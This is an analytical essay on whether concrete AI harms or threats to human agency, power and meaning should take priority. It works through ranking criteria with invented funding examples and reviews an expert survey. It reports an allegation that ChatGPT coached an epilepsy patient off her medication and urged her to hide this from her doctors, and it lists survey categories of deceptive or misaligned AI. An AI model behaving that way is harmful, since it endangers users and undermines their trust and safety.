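# Which AI harms should come first: concrete harms, or threats to human agency and meaning?

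## What does it mean for one AI harm to come before another?

Researchers, campaigners, companies and governments disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention and money first. Some focus on measurable damage, such as deaths, fraud, discrimination and cyberattacks. Others focus on threats to people's power over their own lives and politics, and to the activities that give their lives purpose. Many people worry about both but still have to decide what to fund, study or legislate on next, and that decision depends a good deal on what they mean by "first".

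In January 2026 Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about reducing her anti-seizure drug. Her parents allege that the chatbot produced a day-by-day schedule for going from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days, and that some of its replies encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctors. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued on 27 October, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used an older model that is no longer available. The allegations are unproven. Other families have brought similar suits, including Megan Garcia's family, which sued the chatbot company Character.AI.

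The other case is a public office that keeps its elected head but leaves every decision to AI. Victor Miller proposed this when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. He promised that a chatbot called VIC would make all the decisions of the office, as Wolfson (2024) reported in *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor*. Wyoming law allows only qualified electors to run, so the ballot listed Miller rather than the chatbot. He won 327 of more than 11,000 votes, according to the OECD's *Cheyenne Mayoral Candidate Concedes After AI Governance Pledge* (2024).

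Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, has let ChatGPT draft ordinances without any pledge to do so. Its unelected manager, Lee Spell, gave a journalist all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions, which became the basis of Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). In December 2025 Spell gave the chatbot another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked for a Kingsland version. It produced a draft in under a minute, and the council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the council rescinded it after another two months, when it emerged that the city had held no public hearing. For an ordinance on water backflow, Spell typed one sentence and then answered "yes" to each further document ChatGPT offered. The council approved that package almost verbatim,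 including a $25 yearly fee that the city's water superintendent later called an error, since owners should have paid it only once. El País (Uruguay)'s *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT* recounts that when the journalist asked Spell to explain one decision in a resolution that halted apartment building, Spell told him to ask GPT. Spell maintains that every ordinance gets human review and that ChatGPT is "not running the city".

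Nobody in Kingsland died, and the measurable damage is small. Two people could agree on every fact in both stories and still disagree about whether Wan's death or Kingsland is more pressing.

### What a harm can damage

Concrete harm is damage to identifiable people or property that someone can observe and count, such as death, injury, financial loss or a wrongful arrest. Damage counts as concrete harm even when its cause is disputed, as it is in the death by suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents sued OpenAI, and the company answered that Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm or contributed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A concrete harm can also leave a person's control over her life almost unchanged. For example, a retired teacher who loses $3,000 to a caller with a cloned voice is poorer but otherwise lives as she did before.

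Human agency is people's practical ability to make and carry out choices that shape their own lives and their society. It can shrink without any concrete harm. If every AI-written ordinance in Kingsland were excellent, residents would have no countable losses. They could still vote out the council, but they would have less agency because the council would have chosen very little of what was in those ordinances.

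Autonomy, the part of agency that concerns one person's choices, means deciding for one's own reasons, without manipulation or dependence. Political power is a share in the decisions that bind everyone. A woman who asks a chatbot whom to date, what to eat and when to ring her mother has given up much of her autonomy, but her vote still counts as much as her neighbour's. A dissident under a dictatorship may have the opposite problem, because he thinks for himself but has no political power. Power concentration means that a few people or organisations accumulate economic or political power by owning or controlling AI. In Kingsland, by contrast, the council lost some influence over its own laws, but nobody obviously gained it, unless one counts OpenAI, whose training choices affect every draft.

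Meaning is a person's sense that their life and activities have purpose and worth. A translator may lose her sense of purpose when nobody needs the craft she spent thirty years learning, even though she still has her agency, a good pension and all her rights. A guru's devoted follower may have a strong sense of purpose but hardly any agency, because the guru makes all his decisions for him.

Real cases mix concrete harms with threats to human agency. City News Service reports that The New York Times found Wan voiced concern about the taper at least 158 times but continued it. If her parents' account is right, she had lost some of her autonomy before she died.

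"Harm" may also not be the right word for everything on this list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They include private concentration of power and, from an earlier taxonomy, the "autonomy harms" of users who rely too much on models. But they also hold that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. I think the two positions are compatible, because the same case can raise both kinds of question. The Cheyenne pledge, for example, raises the questions of what damage VIC would have done as mayor and whether a chatbot should govern at all. If VIC had governed well, only the question of legitimacy would remain.

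### The quarrel of 2023 and its widening

The dispute took its present form in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the research institute DAIR (2023) replied that the letter ignored harms already under way. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, according to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 others. Critics responded at once. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Are Trying to Find*, the linguist Emily Bender called the statement a media stunt that drew attention from actual harms, an objection now called the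 distraction argument, and the computer scientist Deborah Raji asked why a problem had to threaten human existence to matter. In June a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, took the critics' side. Since 2025 the argument has widened to agency and power, notably through work on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many separate decisions to hand tasks to AI, without any AI revolt. Transformer offered the Kingsland transcripts as an example of how this might happen.

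Both sides of the dispute raised concerns about power from the beginning. DAIR listed the concentration of power in a few hands among the ongoing harms that the pause letter had left out. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, along with malicious use and misinformation. The release also called for action on harms that people already suffer. Read strictly, the statement ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not rank it against other AI harms.

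### Four senses of "first"

Saying that one AI harm comes before another can mean that it happens earlier, that it should get money and attention first, that it matters more morally, or that it helps cause the other. A harm that comes first in one of these senses may not come first in the others.

Chatbot-related deaths come early in time, since families are already in court over them, but a death usually comes late in a chain of causes. Wan's parents trace hers back to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Under it, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. That contrast is central to the family's legal argument, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.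 On their account, a company's decision about its rules came before the death and helped make it possible. Few would call the decision worse than the death, but someone who wants to prevent the next death might sensibly start with the rules.

Rule by a few people through AI has not yet happened in its full form, but many would give it enormous moral weight because it could last for generations and remove the means of undoing it. Even so, if nobody knows how to spend the next million dollars usefully on preventing it, the money would be better spent on a smaller harm with a known remedy.

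Much of the argument in 2023 moved from one of these senses to another. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) held that other AI risks were as important as extinction and much more urgent. They therefore treated the two as equal in moral weight but present harms as earlier in time, and concluded that present harms should have priority. The step from "sooner" to "priority" relies on the premise that people can reduce present risks now, whereas most signatories, they thought, believed runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that no one could foresee. They also made the causal argument that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people fear from a rogue AI, and could do it earlier.

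One reply is that a later harm may need money sooner. Hendrycks made this point in the press release, using the example of pandemics, which the public had paid little attention to before COVID-19. If safeguards take years to build, the date of a harm is a poor guide to when to spend money on preventing it. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) made a related criticism of the Nature editorial, arguing that an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong. They reason from how serious a harm would be to how much attention it deserves. This argument has its own gap, because a grave error justifies precautions only if it is likely enough and the precautions do some good.

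### Why "near-term against long-term" is a poor name

People often describe the whole dispute as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared how several writers defined the two labels and found that the definitions measured different things, sometimes within one text. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

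- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future;
- certainty: how well people understand the issue, and how speculative it is;
- extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or mainly at very large ones.

Labelling harms "near-term" or "long-term" can hide problems that fit both descriptions. An algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations, which makes it near-term by capability and long-term by impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases. The labels also help people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's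 argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and could make progress. They find the same doubt in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that he does not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was questioning whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet, and it could still turn out to be serious.

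Their evidence is a close reading of a few texts, which is enough to show that the labels are used inconsistently but not to estimate how many people use them in each way.

The table places four harms on the four dimensions. The placements are rough, and some of them are themselves in dispute.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-related deaths | Current systems | Immediate | The deaths are certain; the chatbot's share in causing them is contested | One life at a time; total unknown |
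| AI-aided biological attack | Current or somewhat stronger systems | Fast once an attack begins | Has not happened; likelihood contested | Possibly very many deaths |
| Loss of skill through reliance on AI | Current systems | Gradual, over years | May already be under way; hard to measure | Small for each person, spread over a great many |
| Rule by a few through AI | Mostly stronger systems | Could last for generations | Speculative in its full form | Very large |

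The rows do not fall into two groups. A biological attack would be as concrete a harm as any, but in certainty and extremity it is closer to rule by a few than to chatbot-related deaths. Loss of skill is a threat to agency, but it requires only the systems people already use. So a person who says "near-term harms first", meaning harms from existing AI, has to include loss of skill along with the chatbot deaths, and may have to leave the biological attack for later. DAIR would also object to calling the last row "speculative", at least in its early stages, since it said in 2023 that the companies were already centralising power.

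The labels also change over time. When Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper in February 2020, no publicly available chatbot could have drafted Kingsland's ordinances, so concern about AI-written law would have counted as concern about more advanced systems.

None of the four dimensions covers what a harm damages, which is what divides the people in this dispute. Two people can agree about when a harm will arrive, how likely it is and how many people it will affect, yet rank it differently because one is concerned with lives lost and the other with who makes decisions. Prunkl and Whittlestone do allow for moral disagreement behind people's priorities. They give two examples: whether we owe more to people now alive than to future people, and whether the worst off should come first. They don't include how much a life weighs against a say in one's own government.

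## What criteria rank AI harms, and how do they change the order?

To rank AI harms, people have to decide how much a life weighs against a say in one's own government. They also have to decide how to treat harms that may never happen, harms that nobody knows how to reduce and harms that nobody can undo. Any of these decisions can change the order, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a foundation is choosing between three programmes that cost $10 million each:

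- Programme A tackles a present harm, such as dangerous medical advice from chatbots, that will kill 1,000 people over the next five years. It would cut those deaths by 30%.
- Programme B tackles an AI-aided attack that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill one million people. It would cut that chance by 2%, from 1% to 0.98%.
- Programme C tackles a 10% chance that 50 million people lose their political freedom for good because a small group takes power with AI's help. It would cut that chance by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%.

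### Expected harm

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The case for using it is that a funder who always chooses the largest expected reduction in harm should prevent the most harm over many choices.

If nobody acts, A will cause 1,000 deaths and B an expected 10,000 (a 1% chance of a million), so the attack is the bigger problem. But spending the money on A would avert 300 deaths, compared with an expected 200 for B, so it would save more lives in A. The benefit is also more certain in A. If the estimates are right, the money will save about 300 people there, whereas in B it has only a one-in-5,000 chance of making any difference. Otherwise, the foundation spends $10 million and saves nobody. Expected harm is an average over many gambles, so it is a poorer guide for a foundation that will gamble only once.

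Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the rule to ISO 31000, the risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). On their reading, it advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then spend in proportion to expected harm. The standard itself, *Risk management* (ISO, 2018), is looser. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and allows likelihood to be judged subjectively and described in general terms. Its clauses on analysing risks list likelihood and the size of the consequences alongside other factors, including timing, existing controls and levels of confidence. It leaves each organisation to set criteria that reflect its own values, and its clauses on criteria, analysis and evaluation don't tell organisations to multiply likelihood by impact.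 Another ISO document, Guide 51, comes closer to the rule. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that the guide defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, though a combination need not be a product.

Spending in proportion to expected harm would also be a mistake in this example. The foundation would give B ten times as much money as A, even though the same amount saves 50% more lives when spent on A.

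### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual remedy is to rank problems by what extra money would achieve. Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for this around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the encyclopaedia entry *ITN framework*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses that form in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

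good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The factors are scale, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) and neglectedness. Multiplying them gives the good done per dollar, because the percentages cancel. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on the danger in programme C, and doubling this would remove 10% of the danger. Another $10 million would raise spending by 10% and remove about 1% of the danger, sparing 50,000 people in expectation. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same $10 million would raise spending by only 1% and spare about 5,000.

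Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually achieves less. But neglect is a good sign only when others have ignored a problem for bad reasons, and they may have ignored it because nobody can do anything about it. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives this factor too much weight, and 80,000 Hours itself warns that informal versions of the framework can count the same thing twice. A foundation that gave C a bonus for being neglected would be double counting, because the 1% figure already allows for how little others spend.

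A harm's rank also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours notes that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, "AI-generated child abuse images" might outrank "harms to children from AI", though the images are among those harms. 80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest factor to score, because it depends on predicting what extra effort would achieve.

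The framework also lacks a common unit for scale. 80,000 Hours compares problems by extinction risk, economic output, the incomes of the world's poorest two billion people and years of healthy life, and calls the trade-offs between these measures "extremely uncertain". None of them covers political freedom, so a foundation scoring programme C would have to add a measure that does.

### The exchange rate between deaths and freedom

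In expectation, Programme C spares 50,000 people the lasting loss of their political freedom. To compare that with saving 300 lives, the foundation needs an exchange rate between deaths and losses of freedom. If one death is as bad as 100 such losses, C counts as 500 deaths averted and comes first. If one death is as bad as 1,000 such losses, C counts as 50 and comes last. C ties with A at about 167 losses per death and with B at 250. Two people could therefore accept every estimate in the example and still disagree about whether C comes first or last.

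Surveys offer some evidence of how people make such trades. In spring 2020, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues asked people in seven countries how many of every 100 expected COVID deaths a policy would have to prevent before they would support it (*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, 2023). The control group's average answer was 49 for letting the government track the phones of people who had tested positive, and 55 for letting it track everyone's. Other respondents first read about exponential spread and overwhelmed hospitals, which lowered the averages by about 11 and 14 deaths. So people will say how many deaths a policy must prevent to justify giving up a liberty, and they require fewer when they are more frightened. Their answers do not transfer to programme C, however. The tracking was to last only for the epidemic, and because the question did not fix the total number of deaths, the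 answers can't be converted into a number of people per death.

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, studied a more lasting loss, that of free elections. They showed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States pairs of imaginary societies that differed in income, health insurance, free elections and other features. From people's choices and ratings, they calculated that the average person would give up free elections only if their own income roughly tripled. But the incomes on offer ran only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, far below a tripling, so the study is better evidence that people value elections highly than of the exact price. Converting that price into an equivalent number of deaths would also require a monetary value for a life.

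Experts who rank AI harms face the same problem. Saeri and colleagues used a severity rubric that puts more than one million deaths on the same level as worldwide authoritarian lock-in, though they concede that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. If lock-in affected all eight billion people alive, equating it with one million deaths would make one death equal to 8,000 losses of freedom, while equating it with 100 million would make one death equal to 80. Programme C ranks last if one death equals 8,000 losses of freedom and first if it equals 80.

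Loss of meaning would need a rate of its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but adrift because AI does everything better than they do. The paper discusses these risks in a separate note, outside its main scale of individual, catastrophic and existential harms. Such a loss is hard to place on that scale because it might affect everyone without killing anyone.

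### Irreversibility

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) treats irreversible harms as ethically graver because they cannot be repaired or compensated. Grey and Segerie add that a society cannot learn from a mistake that ends its ability to respond. For these reasons, some researchers want to work on preventing very large, permanent harms, even unlikely ones, alongside current ones.

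If the regime in programme C would rule ten successive populations of 50 million, C spares 500,000 people in expectation. Even if sparing 1,000 people counts as preventing one death, that equals 500 deaths prevented, and C ranks first again. The table shows all the results, with C's figures converted into deaths in the last three columns.

| Programme | Expected harm before any action | Expected harm averted | At 1 to 100 | At 1 to 1,000 | At 1 to 1,000, over ten populations |
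|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present harm | 1,000 deaths | 300 deaths | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| B: attack | 10,000 deaths | 200 deaths | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| C: loss of freedom | 5 million people lose their freedom | 50,000 people keep their freedom | 500 | 50 | 500 |

C's rank depends on a forecast that the regime will rule "for good", which may be wrong. If the regime has a one-in-five chance of falling between each population and the next, it will rule about 4.5 of the ten populations on average. C then counts as about 223 deaths at 1 to 1,000 and drops behind A. Someone might also object that the last column counts later generations only for C, when B's victims would have had descendants too, though philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people are never born.

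Death is also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not put political harms above deadly ones. The two differ in what survivors can do afterward. After the deaths in A, a legislature can still change the rules for chatbots. People under the regime in C may have no legislature that can change anything, which is one way a harm can be upstream of others.

A harm can also be permanent without being widespread. Grey and Segerie call harms "catastrophic" if they reach about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, and "existential" if humanity could never recover its full potential, as under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Laws set different thresholds for catastrophe. The loss in C fits neither of Grey and Segerie's categories, because it is permanent but falls on less than 1% of the people now alive. Someone who ranked harms by those categories could overlook it.

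### Strength of evidence

Strength of evidence is how well supported an estimate is. It matters because poorly supported estimates are more likely to be wrong, and people who pick the programme with the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimated one. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes at first that a programme is not very effective, and moves away from that assumption only as far as the evidence justifies.

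Suppose the 30% figure for A comes from trials, while the figures for B and C are informed guesses. A cautious foundation might halve the guesses. At 1 to 100, C then counts as 250 deaths averted instead of 500, and A leads with 300. The ranking changes because the foundation gives guesses less weight, even though its views on freedom and the size of the danger are the same.

The weak point of this criterion is that evidence is easiest to gather for harms that have already happened and been counted. Deaths linked to chatbots leave medical records and court files, but a gradual loss of political influence may leave very little evidence, and conclusive evidence of a takeover would come only after it was too late to act. A funder who insisted on strong evidence would therefore favour concrete harms regardless of their importance. ISO recognises part of this problem, warning that highly uncertain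 events can be hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. It recommends using several techniques together.

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies automated decisions, suspects a different bias. In its *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp argue that people who calculate long-term risks may underrate dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat to humanity's survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They also acknowledge that showing how common the bias is would take empirical research.

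### Who bears the harm

Many people think a harm is worse if it falls on those who are already badly off or had no say in the risk, but a total of all harm doesn't show who was harmed. *AI Harmonics* (2025) offers a way to rank harms that accounts for this. Analysts sort recorded AI incidents by type of harm and by the group harmed, then put the groups in order of how severely AI could harm them. For each type of harm, they calculate how concentrated it is across the groups, with a version of the curve economists use to measure income inequality. The method needs only an order of severity, so analysts don't have to decide how many times worse harm to one group is than harm to another.

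Somebody still has to choose the order, though, and the method can only use recorded incidents. A small loss of political influence that affects everybody would not look concentrated, and it might never appear in an incident database.

The distribution of harm can also change the order of the three programmes. If most of the people A would save are poor patients who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor, a foundation might give their deaths double weight. A would then count as 600 and overtake C at 1 to 100.

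But concern for disadvantaged people does not always favour concrete harms. Alsan and colleagues found that people with less education or income were less willing to give up civil liberties for public health than better-off people in the same country. Black Americans were also less willing, although COVID hit their communities especially hard. The researchers link this to a long struggle for equal rights and a lack of other routes to political power, such as lobbying. A foundation that used the average trade-off between freedom and health would give freedom less weight than the people with the fewest ways to protect themselves give it.

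### Rights that may not be traded

Some people refuse to trade basic rights for other benefits. Their model is the priority of liberty in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that a just society secures equal basic liberties, such as the vote and freedom of conscience, before it pursues economic and social gains, and that it may restrict a liberty only for the sake of liberty. On this view, no gain in national income could justify taking the vote from a minority. AlgorithmWatch similarly favours approaches to AI ethics in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Such a rule is attractive because it protects people who are so few that others' gains would always outweigh their losses.

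If the foundation gave freedom strict priority over lives, it would choose C over saving 300 people through A, even if C spared only five people instead of 50,000. Few people would accept that, and Rawls's argument does not require it, since he ranked liberty above economic and social advantages but did not claim that it outweighs survival. People also have a right to life, so a rule that puts rights first does not settle the choice between A and C.

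The idea works better as a limit on what a programme may do. If A saved lives by letting the government read everyone's conversations with chatbots, a defender of rights could rule it out however many people it saved. But if all three programmes respect people's rights, this limit excludes none of them, and the foundation still has to choose.

Early in the pandemic, 77% of the respondents surveyed by Alsan and colleagues said they would sacrifice some civil liberties, ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. This is evidence against the claim that everyone regards such rights as sacred. It is less of a problem for Rawls, because one of the main purposes of a basic right is to protect people from a majority willing to sacrifice it.

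### Objections to the sums

AlgorithmWatch objects that calculations like those for the three programmes have a false precision. The chance that AI will help someone seize power is estimated by asking experts about something that has never happened, not by repeated trials, as the chance of rolling a six is. Saeri and colleagues say that their survey's figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. In the example, if B's 1% could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, B would avert between 20 and 2,000 deaths. Nobody would then know whether A or B is better, even though the calculation ranks A first, with 300 deaths averted to B's 200.

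AlgorithmWatch also thinks the mathematics only looks neutral. Extinction is much easier to quantify than dignity or justice, so people who rely on calculation tend to give dignity too little weight without arguing that it matters less.

A deeper objection is that lives and freedom may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose the foundation cannot decide between A and C. If they were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to A should make it the better choice. But many people who were torn when A saved 300 lives would still be torn if it saved 310. If their indecision is justified, the programmes are not equal and neither is better, so no exchange rate between lives and freedom can be correct.

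The usual reply is that any budget implies a weighting, even if no one writes it down. If the foundation believes the estimates and funds A instead of C, it acts as though one death matters at least as much as 167 people's lasting loss of freedom. Keeping the money would also be a choice. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, similarly argues that where "doing nothing" is just one of the options, people have to work with rough estimates of uncertain probabilities because they have nothing better.

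This reply is correct, but an outsider cannot infer the foundation's values from its budget. The foundation may have chosen A because it doubted that C would work. And if Raz is right, neither programme was better, so the choice would show only which one it picked. The calculation can still help without an exact rate. A trustee who does not know whether one death equals 400 or 4,000 losses of freedom can still conclude that C comes last if the loss falls on one population, because both figures are well above 250.

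### Tiny probabilities and Price's argument

Calculations of expected harm are least reliable when the stakes are enormous. If the regime in C could rule 10,000 successive populations, C would still count as 500 deaths at 1 to 1,000 even if the chance of a takeover fell from 10% to 0.01%. Anyone free to assume a long enough future can rank almost any programme first. AlgorithmWatch thinks this happens in practice, because once extinction is considered, people can dismiss any harm that affects only the present as unimportant by comparison.

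Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a potential failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned against launching in freezing weather, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100.

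Price suggests commercial aviation as a better comparison for a threat to the whole species. With about three serious accidents a year and 100,000 flights a day, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He offers that figure as a very crude upper limit on the extinction risk that people should accept from AI. He also concludes that people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously, just as criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

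Price considers the objection that this principle would forbid almost everything, since anyone can claim that something might end the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the Challenger case, a one-in-100 chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of 0.07 lives. A threat to eight billion people reaches the same expected loss at a probability of about one in 114 billion, and nobody could investigate every danger with odds that low. Price replies that people should rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities leading researchers give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His reply depends on those estimates, which are the kind of subjective judgement that AlgorithmWatch distrusts. It also gives little help with dangers that experts themselves consider very unlikely.

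The argument is a much stronger reason to study a risk than to spend most of the money on it, since precautions may achieve nothing or even do harm. For example, a government might respond to the danger of an attack by putting powerful AI under the control of a few companies. But research often costs little compared with the spending decision it informs. In the invented example, the foundation could spend $200,000 on finding out whether B's 1% is closer to 0.1% or to 10%. At 0.1%, B would avert 20 deaths and the foundation could drop it, while at 10%, B would avert 2,000 and easily beat A.

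## How do experts and the public rank AI harms?

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of harm from 24 AI risks. The core research team came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America, and most worked at universities or other research organisations. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

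The 24 risks come from an earlier MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They range from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Two are especially relevant to the dispute over agency and meaning. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people handing key decisions to AI until they feel disempowered or can no longer shape a fulfilling life. "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" includes a world full of AI-generated work where people no longer value human skill.

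For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They also picked the three risks that worried them most.

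### What the experts put first

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts naming it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
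| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% | Outside the top five |

The order within the table means very little, because the averages differ by at most 0.05 points and the confidence intervals for the chances of catastrophe overlap heavily. The interval is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities.

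A different measure would also have produced a different top five. Misaligned AI, which acts against the goals of its designers or users, had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information, but its average severity was lower. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the average is the sum of each severity level's number multiplied by its probability. A risk certain to do "substantial" harm, which for deaths means between 1 and 99, therefore scores 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, although it has a 50% chance of causing something like a million deaths. Ranking by the average favours risks that will probably do moderate damage over those with a small chance of doing enormous damage, which rank higher by chance of catastrophe.

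Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, and power centralization and "inequality and unemployment" were at 11% each. All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe within five years. The overall chance of a catastrophe is unclear, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined figure and they expect the risks to be correlated. For example, a race between developers and the release of a dangerous model could be two descriptions of one disaster. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the chance for the most likely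 single risk, 21.5%.

The individual figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but a catastrophe was defined as roughly 800 million deaths rather than one million. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues.

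Neither loss of human agency nor devaluation of human effort ranked in the top five for severity or concern. With pragmatic mitigations, neither had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. This only partly supports putting concrete harms first, because power centralization also threatens human agency, and it ranked fourth for severity and second for concern. Large-scale disinformation and influence ranked third for concern (22.1%), followed by "loss of consensus reality" (21.6%, tied with dangerous capabilities), in which people stop sharing a common picture of the facts. So three of the experts' five leading concerns were largely about political agency, while harms to personal autonomy and meaning ranked lower.

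The case for power centralization is a little weaker than its rank suggests, because the full category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Some experts may have chosen it because they worry about who gets rich. One panellist linked the two concerns, calling the category "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

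The experts did not agree on which risks concerned them most. If each had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Roughly twice that share chose the leading concern, weapons and cyberattacks, so nearly three-quarters left it out of their top three.

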